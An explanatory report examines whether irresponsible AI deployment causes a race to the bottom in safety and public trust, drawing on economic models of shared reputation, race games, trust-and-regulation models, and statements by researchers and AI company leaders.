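# Whether irresponsible deployment drives a race to the bottom in AI safety and public trust

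## The argument and the steps it depends on

A race to the bottom is a process in which each competitor lowers its standards because others have, until everyone's standards are lower than any of them wanted. Researchers, journalists and the heads of AI companies have warned of such a race in artificial intelligence, especially in its deployment. Deployment means putting an AI system into real use, whether by the company that built it or by an organisation that adopts it, such as a bank or a hospital. The warnings concern public trust and safety, which covers both whether a system works as intended and how easily someone can misuse it. The argument is that a company that releases a system too early wins business and puts pressure on other companies to test their own systems less, and that when the system fails, people think worse of AI in general.

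Much of the debate is about frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the most capable general models. The reasoning applies equally to a small firm with one product, and that case is easier to follow.

### The four steps

Two firms might each build a chatbot to answer pharmacy customers' questions about their medicines. Both know that six months of testing with pharmacists would catch most of the dangerous mistakes, and both would rather sell a safe product. Even firms like these can end up with less safety than they wanted, so the argument in its strongest form doesn't depend on managers being greedy or stupid.

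Step 1 is that a firm gains by deploying carelessly. The first firm stops testing after two months, launches in spring and signs up the largest pharmacy chains before its rival has a product to sell.

Step 2 is that people blame all AI for the firm's failures. In summer the chatbot tells several customers to double their dose of a blood thinner. Reporters call it "an AI chatbot", and hardly anyone remembers who made it. A reputation spillover is a change in how people judge one firm caused by another firm's conduct. Firms have a shared reputation when the public cannot tell them apart or does not try to. The second firm could instead gain from the failure if the chains cancel their contracts and buy from it, which is called a switching effect.

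Step 3 is that lost trust reduces adoption or public permission. Customers go back to asking the pharmacist, chains cancel plans to buy a chatbot, and the state legislature bans automated advice on medicines. The second firm loses its market even though its own product has harmed nobody.

Step 4 is that competitors respond by taking less care. The second firm concludes that its extra four months of testing gained it nothing, since its rival won the contracts and both shared the blame, so it tests its next product for two months.

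The second firm has two reasons for that last decision. The first is the rival's head start, which would have hurt the firm even if the chatbot had never given a wrong answer. The second is that a good reputation brings little benefit when the public does not tell firms apart. Only the second reason depends on steps 2 and 3.

### Trust, adoption and public permission

Step 3 involves trust, adoption and public permission, which people often treat as one thing. Trust is the expectation that a system, or the company behind it, will do what it should without someone checking every time. Adoption means people and organisations buying and using AI systems. Public permission is the willingness of voters, courts and governments to let a technology be built and used at all.

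People can adopt a product they don't fully trust if it is useful enough. Trent (2026), in *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers*, describes software developers who use AI tools heavily while doubting their accuracy, because the tools make them more productive. Trent, a technology blogger, does not name the surveys behind this claim, but the pattern is plausible, since many people also rely on a satnav they have learned to double-check.

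An industry can lose public permission even if no customers leave. Households seldom choose which reactor their electricity comes from, yet Germany closed all 17 of its nuclear power plants after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Permission can also shrink for reasons that have little to do with careless releases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei interprets public hostility to data centres as largely an expression of wider economic anxieties about AI. As chief executive of Anthropic, he is hardly a neutral observer, but if he is even partly right, a fall in public permission is not by itself evidence that a failed product caused it.

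### Harming competitors and making them careless

People in this debate tend to conflate the claim that one firm's carelessness harms other firms (steps 2 and 3) with the claim that it makes them careless too (step 4). The first claim can be true even if the second is false.

The best-known recent warning makes only the first claim. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, published in March 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compares AI with nuclear power. It warns that one large AI disaster could bring a public backlash and burdensome regulation, but it does not argue that rival companies would become careless. In the early 1970s more than half of Americans supported building more reactors. Support fell after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and by 1984 nearly two-thirds opposed expansion. The full text in Just Security,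 an online journal, cites a statistical analysis that associates the accident with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, countries were over 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants than before it. These associations cannot by themselves separate the effects of the accidents from those of other changes in the same years, such as rising construction costs.

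Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, prefers the comparison with the Hindenburg, the airship whose 1937 fire destroyed public confidence in airships. In *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'*, a Guardian report (Sample, 2026), he blames commercial pressure to release products before anyone fully understands their flaws. In his account, that pressure is the cause, at step 1, and a loss of public confidence is the result. Michigan Online's teaching material *Erosion of trust* similarly links the short-run commercial gains of hype to a long-run loss of public confidence. The industry seems to share the worry. Futurism's *Blast Radius* relays reporting by The Economist that a Chernobyl-style event is on the minds of AI leaders.

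Other critics press the second claim, and their argument hardly depends on public trust. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He charged that the two were racing each other towards systems that people may be unable to control. Days later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a race to the bottom, driven by commercial incentives, can make AI's risks more acute. Karpf, who is otherwise a critic of Amodei, agreed entirely with that statement in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

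In at least one case, the first claim held and the second did not. The Three Mile Island accident hurt every company that ran a reactor, and the industry responded by creating and funding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects plants. This is self-regulation, in which an industry sets rules and enforces them on its own members. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) uses the case to show that an industry-wide loss of trust can give companies a reason to cooperate. A failure might also lead governments to stop a race. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that a Chernobyl-scale disaster might prompt them to regulate AI, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*.

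Carelessness can also spread without any public failure. OpenAI's article describes a hypothetical company that fears a competitor will beat it to market with an image recognition model, so it releases its own after limited in-house testing and hopes nothing goes wrong. If nothing does, the public never hears about the risk, and the next company has one more reason to take a similar one.

### Why the usual incentives may be too weak

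The obvious objection to step 1 is that unsafe products lose money. The fullest answer is in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote when all three worked at OpenAI. It starts from three ordinary incentives to make products safe. Customers avoid dangerous products or pay less for them, and a firm that sells one damages its reputation. Liability law makes firms pay for the harm they cause. Regulators set minimum standards and punish firms that miss them.

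These three incentives explain why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues wrote that in established industries, the incentives together raise the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers find acceptable. They thought each incentive was weaker for AI.

Customers can reward a safer product only if they can tell that it is safer. A passenger cannot judge the safety of the software that flies an aeroplane, nor can a pharmacy chain judge that of a neural network whose decisions its own makers struggle to explain. Customers could compare accident records, but only after the harm has happened, and some harm is irreversible. Developers may not know how safe their system is either, so an overconfident company can test too little without intending to compromise safety.

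Liability works badly when harm is spread thinly across many people or falls on third parties. Courts in the United States use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and an error hurts the defendant, who did not buy the software. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, have no single responsible party to sue. A very large disaster could cost more than any company or insurer can pay.

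Regulators would need a detailed understanding of a technology that changes quickly, and AI companies can generally move to another country. There was also little regulation aimed at AI when Askell and colleagues wrote. That is less true now. Amodei lists transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic supported from 2025 on. These laws were meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Disclosure gives customers and regulators better information, but it does not by itself oblige a company to test for longer. Amodei now wants binding tests by outside parties and a government power to block a release, modeled on aviation.

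Frye (2025), in *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, holds that the legal, financial and reputational costs of neglecting AI risk are rising even without formal rules, and that companies with good oversight will earn consumers' trust. If so, step 1 fails for a growing number of firms, because carelessness no longer saves them money. Evidence can settle this, since it is a claim about money.

### Five conditions for cooperation

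Even if companies have only weak incentives to be careful, a race to the bottom does not necessarily follow, because companies that all prefer the careful outcome have a reason to help each other reach it. Askell and colleagues define cooperation as each company maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, which still lets them compete on everything else.

Five conditions make this more likely. Each firm thinks the other will probably be careful too (high trust, meaning trust between companies, not public trust). Both gain a lot if both are careful (shared upside). A careful firm loses little if its rival is careless (low exposure). A careless firm gains little over a careful rival (low advantage). Both lose a lot if both are careless (shared downside). OpenAI's article illustrates low exposure with a common rule, which is a limit that binds every competitor at once. Manufacturers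 had to stop using lead in solder if they wanted to sell electronics in the EU, so one that kept using it was no threat to the rest.

Askell and colleagues put the conditions into a simple game. Let *p* be the probability, in one firm's eyes, that its rival will be careful. Let *a* be the firm's payoff if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless, and *d* if both are careless. Care is then the better choice when

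*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Invented numbers for the two chatbot firms show how a reputation spillover changes this calculation. In the right-hand column, both firms lose 2 whenever at least one is careless, because the public blames both.

| Outcome for one firm | Payoff with no spillover | Payoff with a spillover of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful (*a*) | 3 | 3 |
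| Careful, rival careless (*b*) | 0 | −2 |
| Careless, rival careful (*c*) | 4 | 2 |
| Both careless (*d*) | 1 | −1 |

With no spillover, a careless firm earns 1 more than a careful one whatever its rival does, so trust between them doesn't help. With the spillover, being careful is more profitable once *p* is above one half. A firm that expects its rival to be careful has a shared reputation to protect, while one that expects a careless rival will take the loss anyway and may as well save the cost of testing. Steps 2 and 3 can therefore either lead to step 4, as the argument usually assumes, or prevent it, depending on what the firms expect of each other. There are formal models of this with more realistic assumptions.

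Askell and colleagues acknowledge limits to their analysis. Firms can take more or less care, may underinvest in it without meaning to, and often cannot tell whether a competitor has kept its word. Real companies also interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a game played once.

The paper's largest caveat is that being first may bring little advantage. Early entrants can lock in customers and hire scarce talent, but latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some business scholars think latecomers often do better. If that is true in AI, companies gain less by cutting tests to launch sooner. The paper therefore analyzes "more pessimistic scenarios" with at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and makes no forecast. In the pharmacy example, the value of launching first depends on whether the chains would have switched to a better chatbot in autumn.

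### The case for a race to the top

The opposing view is that competition can raise standards. In a race to the top, competitors copy or outdo each other's higher standards, and Amodei has made this idea the rationale for Anthropic's existence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives his fullest account. A safety-minded company publishes its techniques, and others adopt them. Its detailed risk reports help the public oversee the whole industry. Its good practices also attract recruits. Amodei says he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few hires have done so. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

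This directly contradicts step 4, and it is plausible where engineers are scarce and can choose their employer. But Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and he doesn't count the practices that spread this way or those that did not. He also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and admits a tension in the method, which works best for the company in the lead even though being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, sums up the strategy as building the most powerful AI first so that a safety-conscious lab sets the norms. Amodei rejects that reading and says "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind.

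By 2026 Amodei no longer thought setting a good example was enough. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted in Lockwood's reading notes, he called legislation "the only solution" as the commercial race heats up. In September he asked companies and governments to coordinate on slowing the growth of AI's capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Karpf replied that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow, and that the industry may be the wrong party to police itself. Both camps accept that commercial pressure lowers standards, but they disagree about how far one company's good example can counter it.

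### What could test each step

Step 1 is a question about revenue. Testing it requires comparing sales, market shares, fines and lawsuits between firms that released early and firms that waited. This comparison is difficult because an early product may have sold well due to its quality rather than its timing.

Researchers can test step 2 with experiments in which people read about one company's failure and then judge another company. They can also track competitors' sales and share prices after a real scandal, but these figures show only the combined effect of reputation spillover and switching. A result near zero may mean that two large effects cancelled each other out.

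Opinion surveys alone cannot establish step 3, because people use things they distrust. Establishing it requires records of use, votes, court rulings and laws, ideally from technologies whose early accidents happened long enough ago to show whether adoption recovered.

Step 4 requires evidence of what competitors did after a rival's release or failure: how long they tested, what they postponed, and which of their own rules they loosened or tightened. Laboratory games about racing help isolate the motive, and evidence from other industries shows what happened to quality when a new competitor arrived. Companies' own explanations are weaker evidence, because a firm that wants to release early has a strong reason to say its rivals forced it to. Only a comparison with what the firm would have done without those rivals can show whether that is true.

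## What economic models of shared reputation and racing predict

Economists have mostly modeled the second pharmacy firm's two reasons for cutting its testing separately. Models of shared reputation deal with the lack of credit for careful work, and race models deal with the rival's head start. Both kinds can show what has to be true for carelessness to spread, but not how AI companies actually behave, so they bear mainly on step 4.

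### How a shared reputation weakens the motive to be careful

The starting point is George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which is about used cars. Suppose half the cars on sale are worth $10,000 and half are worth $4,000, and buyers can't tell which is which. They will pay about $7,000 for any car. An owner who wants at least $8,000 for a good one keeps it, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $4,000. Each car's quality is fixed, so no seller becomes more careless. Applied to AI, the model predicts that careful firms leave the market or never enter it.

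Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) models a group over time as its members choose how to behave. Outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly, so they also judge members by the group's record. If the group has behaved badly, they hesitate to trust even newcomers who have done nothing wrong. Newcomers then gain little by staying honest, so they behave like everyone else and confirm the bad reputation. A short spell of misconduct can therefore damage a group's reputation long after those responsible have left. Of the classic models, this one comes closest to the whole four-step argument, because distrust itself makes good conduct less rewarding.

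Winfree and McCluskey's *Collective Reputation and Quality* (2005) is about goods such as Washington apples, where shoppers know the region but not the orchard. Each grower can save money by selling slightly worse fruit under the region's good name, and the other growers bear most of the damage. This free-riding gets worse as the number of growers rises, and Winfree and McCluskey saw it as a reason for minimum quality standards.

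A simplified example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose *n* firms sell chatbots that customers can't tell apart. Each firm chooses a quality *q*, which includes how carefully it tests. It earns *v* times the average quality of all the chatbots, and its own quality costs it *cq*²/2, so each improvement costs more than the last. A firm's profit is

*v* × (average quality) − *cq*²/2

When one of the *n* firms raises its quality by one unit, average quality rises by only 1/*n*, so the firm earns an extra *v*/*n*. The improvement costs it *cq*. It stops improving when the cost equals the extra earnings, at *q* = *v*/(*nc*). If the firms decided together, they would count the benefit to all of them, and each would choose *q* = *v*/*c*.

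With *v* = 100, *c* = 10 and five firms, the results are as follows.

| How the firms choose | Quality of each firm | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Together | 10 | 500 |
| Separately, with all credit shared | 2 | 180 |
| Separately, with half the credit going to the firm itself | 6 | 420 |

All five firms would prefer the first row, but an agreement to stay there would be fragile, because a firm that dropped to 2 while the others stayed at 10 would earn 820 instead of 500.

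In the third row, customers credit half of a firm's quality to that firm alone and half to the industry. An extra unit of quality then brings the firm 50 from its own reputation and 10 from the shared one, so it chooses a quality of 6. This partial attribution recovers most of the lost profit. If reporters had named the maker of the chatbot that gave the wrong dose, its competitors would have had more reason to keep testing.

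### Why a spillover alone does not start a spiral

The example explains why care might be low, but not why it would fall further after a rival's failure. Suppose one of the five firms, each at a quality of 2, stops testing and drops to 0. The average falls to 1.6, and each of the other four loses 40 in revenue, which is the reputation spillover described in steps 2 and 3. The four still choose 2, because an extra unit of quality still brings in 20 and costs the same as before.

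Carelessness spreads only if it lowers what other firms gain from being careful, which can happen when it drives customers away. Suppose *v*, previously fixed at 100, now equals 50 times last year's average quality because disappointed customers stay away. When one firm's quality drops to 0, *v* falls to 80 and the other four firms choose a quality of 1.6. That lowers the average to 1.28 and *v* to 64, and quality keeps falling towards zero. If customers react half as strongly, so that *v* is 50 plus 25 times last year's average, the four firms' quality stops falling at about 1.7. Both versions assume that firms ignore their own effect on next year's customers.

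The four firms are more careful under another assumption, that a legislature will ban medical chatbots unless their average quality is at least 1.8. The four can prevent the ban by raising their quality to 2.25, which costs each about 5 more and preserves revenue of 180. But a firm that expects the other three to give up would need a quality of 9 to prevent the ban alone. That would cost 405, so it would give up too. As in the game Askell and colleagues described, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the others.

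### When a shared name raises quality

A shared reputation can also be an advantage. In *The Economics of Collective Brands*, Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues (2011) consider products that customers learn about only by using them. A small vineyard sells too little wine for many drinkers to find out whether it is good, so the vineyard has little reason to invest in quality. Drinkers learn much more about a region with many vineyards. A good regional name is therefore worth more to each vineyard than its own name would be, and this may outweigh the temptation to free-ride.

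In their model, a firm decides once whether to invest and then sells in two periods. In the second, customers pay according to what they learned in the first. A firm on its own has a record of one product, while a group of ten has a record of ten. If the group can see who invests and expel those who don't, larger groups always give a stronger incentive to invest. If it can't, large size can weaken the incentive, because even careful firms sometimes make a bad product, and one more hardly changes a large group's record.

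In one numerical example, a good product is worth 1 to a customer, and investing costs a firm 0.14. A firm that invests makes a good product 95 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a firm that doesn't. A firm on its own would gain only 0.12 from investing, so it doesn't invest. In groups of two to five firms that share a reputation, each member gains more than 0.14 from investing, so members invest even though nobody monitors them. The gain peaks at 0.19 in groups of three. In groups larger than five, the incentive to free-ride is too strong and members don't invest.

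Some evidence supports both effects. Fishman and colleagues cite research on Italian wine in which a brand's reputation rose with the number of bottles it sold and fell with the number of producers sharing the name. They also cite a study by Jin and Leslie, which found that chain restaurants tended to be cleaner than independent ones, but that franchised restaurants invested less in hygiene than those the chain owned.

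This result only partly applies to AI. A well-known company like OpenAI or Google has a long public record, so a shared name adds little to what customers can learn about it. A small start-up has more to gain from one. The group in the model can also choose its members, whereas anyone can call a product AI. The favourable case therefore seems to fit a certified group of chatbot makers better than the AI industry as a whole. A group of any size can still end up with the worst outcome, in which customers expect poor quality and pay accordingly, so no firm has a reason to invest.

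### Races in which speed costs safety

In the models above, nobody gains by being first. Race models add a prize for speed and the assumption that safety slows a firm down. The best known is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), summarises and corrects it.

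In one model, several teams compete to build the same powerful technology. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the best performance wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the technology works without causing a disaster that would harm everyone.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, a leader who is 0.8 ahead can choose a safety level of almost 0.8 and still beat a rival that takes no precautions. With a lead of only 0.02, the leader has to give up almost all safety to be sure of winning, so the race is most dangerous when the teams are close.

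Armstrong and colleagues concluded that if the teams are hostile enough to each other, the race becomes riskier as they learn more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. This would be an argument for secrecy. Emery and colleagues traced the result to the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. In their own model, better performance only makes victory more likely. Teams then cut corners when they discover they are level, but compete less when they discover they are far apart. Unless small leads are nearly decisive, the second effect tends to be stronger and openness makes the race safer.

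They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's technology can cause harm. When overall safety depends on every team's precautions, each team relies partly on the others and takes fewer of its own, which is the same problem the apple growers face.

The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts the balance towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda says in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026)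 that they do so "because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

This offers a less cynical explanation of why companies spend billions building AI while warning about it and asking for regulation. They may want a common rule because it would free them from pressure they cannot resist alone. But the request doesn't reveal the motive, since a firm that only wanted to burden smaller rivals would ask for the same thing.

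The model also implies that restricting computing power to slow a race can increase the risk. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, they also lower the risk because the firms spend enough of them on safety. They raise the risk only when the number of firms exceeds the critical number.

### When rivals hold back without a rule

Even a race between firms that care only about profit need not end badly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a full stop to a fixed maximum. Safety research advances at a steady rate between those two extremes. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and the risk tends to grow as that gap widens.

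The firms therefore have to weigh faster growth against a shared danger. In the model, a firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises at full speed and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's does. If both race, profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both keep pace with safety research, which moves at a fraction *g* of full speed, profits grow at *g* × (*α* − *β*). Racing together is worse for both once the risk of disaster, expressed as a constant rate, exceeds the difference:

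(1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*)

Suppose racing makes profits grow by 10 percent a year and safety research moves at half speed. Both firms would then do better by holding back if racing carried a risk of more than 5 percent a year.

That doesn't guarantee that the firms will hold back. When risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither firm would gain by changing its own behaviour. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria. A firm that expects its rival to race regardless can't remove the danger by pausing and would only lose profit. When risk is high, restraint is the only equilibrium, because a firm in the lead would rather stop and wait than increase the danger further.

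Fast safety research and patient owners both make restraint easier, but fast safety research alone cannot rule out a race. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that builds a more capable system internally and reveals it only months later can gain a large lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see transparency about unreleased systems as a condition for restraint. Like the spillover in the two chatbot firms' payoffs, a shared loss can keep firms careful if each can see what the other is doing.

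### How much faster a race might be

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tried to quantify the difference between racing and restraint. His model covers a "takeoff period" in which AI speeds up its own development. The period begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out the value of all three. If none occurs, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning.

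In the main scenario, three racing labs finish in 18 months. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months.

| Scenario | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
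| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The reason for the gap lies in how much each lab demands in return for a delay. Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard. Slower work gives safety research more time, so *V* is positive in the main scenario. A racing lab slows down only until

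*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, *κ* is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Waiting costs 0.25 percent a month. Each of the three labs counts only its own third of the danger that its speed adds, so it would need a month of delay to cut the hazard by three times that much, or 0.75 percent. The contest for the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, so a lab accepts the delay only if it cuts the hazard by about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, no lab can gain on another by speeding up and the labs count the whole danger, so a cut of 0.25 percent is enough.

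Most of the pressure therefore seems to come from the contest for the prize, which accounts for an average of 65 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. The share depends on which cause is removed first, because the two causes amplify each other. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap, but removing it when the labs already count the full danger of their own research closes only 39 percent.

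One lab can do much less by itself. If it cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. This fits Amodei's later view that setting a good example is not enough.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by one firm. In their model, a credible commitment to go slower should lead competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with what each lab owns anyway, but speed up if it is small. With three labs, the threshold is a prize three times what each lab owns anyway, and his main scenario is exactly at that threshold.

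Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each lab gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could still lead labs to spend more on safety. If every lab raised its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. The drop would be larger if the labs didn't use the added safety to race faster. Under a common rule, the same safety effort would bring the risk down to 4 percent. The model leaves out any problems the audits might catch, so it can't measure the accord's full effect.

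Complete openness would be as effective as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have to consider the full risk. But actual open-source releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months being compared with 69 is an assumption. Gan took it, along with the 75 percent risk, from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model calculates only what happens when the contest disappears or a common rule applies. Those results are informative about the direction of the effects, but the size of the effects depends heavily on the inputs.

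If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule still cuts it to about 4 percent. The prize then explains on average 44 percent of the gap, so it is no longer the main cause. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, the calibration breaks down, because labs would race past the assumed level even with no prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, which is reasonable but doesn't establish how much higher. The calibration also fails if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months.

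The value of being first matters even more. If a head start improves a lab's odds only half as much, racing labs spend 8 percent of their computing power on capability research instead of 50 percent. The period then lasts 29 months and the risk is 49 percent. Askell and colleagues' caveat about latecomers therefore changes the result here by tens of percentage points.

The model's common rule is also extreme, since a research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt. Progress continues mainly because the labs' total computing power keeps growing. The calculation leaves out what customers would lose by waiting years for better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone other than the labs. If the delay is capped at a year, which is easier to imagine, the risk falls only to 47 percent.

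Perhaps the most important assumption in Gan's model is that each lab chooses its research share once and keeps to it. This rules out strategies such as "I'll slow down as long as you do", which support restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, but labs that could observe and respond to each other might keep one, and he acknowledges that allowing responses could change the result. A key difference between the two papers is therefore what they assume rivals can see and how quickly they can react.

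### What changes when users can refuse

Race models mostly leave the public out. In these models, firms fear a catastrophe, but customers don't stop buying their products after an ordinary failure. Another group of models adds users who can withhold trust, which brings in step 3. These models use evolutionary game theory, in which people copy others who seem to be doing well instead of calculating the best strategy.

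In Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), *Trust AI Regulation?*, users decide whether to adopt AI, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. Let *x* be the share of users who trust AI and *z* the share of regulators who do their job. A developer gains from being safe only if

*u* × *x* × *z* > *c*

where *u* is the penalty for unsafe AI and *c* is the extra cost of safety. In the main examples the penalty is 1.5 and the cost 0.5, so *x* × *z* must exceed one third. If 90 percent of users trust AI but only 30 percent of regulators enforce the rules, safety doesn't pay.

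In the formula, lost trust leads to less care. When users stop adopting AI, *x* falls, and a developer pays for safety without earning anything from it. The worked example needed this link as an extra assumption to produce a spiral. The assumption is realistic to the extent that developers test before their first sale, though a firm with no customers might also leave the market.

In the basic version of the model, regulators always save money by not enforcing the rules, so they don't enforce them. Users then adopt unsafe AI if it does them more good than harm, and refuse it otherwise. Rewarding regulators for catching offenders can help, but it can also produce a cycle. Enforcement leads developers to make safe products, regulators then have no offenders to catch and stop enforcing, and unsafe products return.

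Standards can rise when users trust AI only if regulators have a good record. Regulators' funding depends on adoption, so this gives them a reason to do their job properly, which in turn gives developers a reason to be safe. It works only when enforcement costs little compared with what regulators earn. Alalawi and colleagues note, however, that their model doesn't fully capture races between companies.

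*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as checking less often, since people who fully trust a chatbot don't verify its answers. In the model, users and developers interact repeatedly, and each check reduces the user's payoff.

In the model, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round from a user who adopts its product. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, because it saves more on safety than it expects to pay in penalties. A user who checks leaves after the first of ten rounds, so the unsafe developer averages 0.39 per round from that user. Safe development is therefore more profitable as long as enough users keep checking.

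In simulations with weak penalties, the outcome depended on the cost of checking whether products were safe. When it was low, users kept developers building safe products by withdrawing after bad experiences. At a medium cost, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a high cost, users stopped checking and adopted everything. Developers then exploited them, and both adoption and safety collapsed. This formalizes the sequence in which careless products destroy the market, except that it begins with too much trust. Universal adoption of safe AI was stable without constant checking only if the penalty for unsafe products exceeded the cost of making them safe.

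Both models assume how users behave. They don't test whether people who read about a chatbot's failure stop using chatbots.

### When competition raises spending on safety

Competition can also work in the opposite direction. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a fine. Both the supplier and each agency can reduce such accidents by paying for additional safety training.

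The competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take customers from its rivals, so much of its gain is business its rivals lose. In the model, when five agencies sell fairly similar trips (a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a small cost saving is worth about 2.3 times as much to the agency as to the industry.

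The supplier may spend too little on safety because its work helps every agency, but the fees it negotiates with them recover only part of the benefit. The agencies would willingly pay more as a group, but they don't because each negotiates separately. Adding competitors can also lower total safety spending, because each earns less and has less to protect. Once there are many competitors, the supplier's larger investment can reverse this decline.

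These findings are compatible with the race models because they concern a different kind of harm. Tsoy excludes catastrophes and considers common errors. The business that makes these errors bears their costs, so step 1 fails in this case. The result is therefore more relevant to a bank's customer-service chatbot than to the development of the most powerful AI.

### The assumptions that decide the outcome

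The models disagree mainly because they start from different facts about the market:

- Whether customers can tell firms apart. If they can, a careful firm keeps the reward for its care. If they can't, each firm has a reason to free-ride, especially in a large industry that anyone can join.
- What lost trust does to the reward for being careful. A failure that only makes other firms poorer doesn't change how carefully they work. It makes them less careful if it drives away the customers who would have paid for safety, and more careful if they believe that they can still save the market.
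- The value of being first. The less a head start improves a firm's chance of winning, the less reason it has to race.
- Who pays for the harm. Competition encourages safety when accidents are expensive for the firm that causes them. When the cost falls on everyone, each firm counts only its own part.
- Whether rivals can see and answer each other's moves. Visible progress and quick responses make voluntary restraint possible, while secret progress rewards the firm that breaks it.
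- How much it costs users and regulators to check. Cheap checks make distrust selective, so that it punishes unsafe developers. When checks are expensive, people have to trust or refuse AI as a whole.

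## Experiments on blame and on racing

Experiments can test the assumptions in economic models about how people react to a failed product or to a rival that cuts corners. Several teams have studied whether people blame other AI systems when one fails (step 2), and most find that people do. The evidence on whether competitors copy each other's carelessness (step 4) comes largely from a single game.

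### From one algorithm to the next

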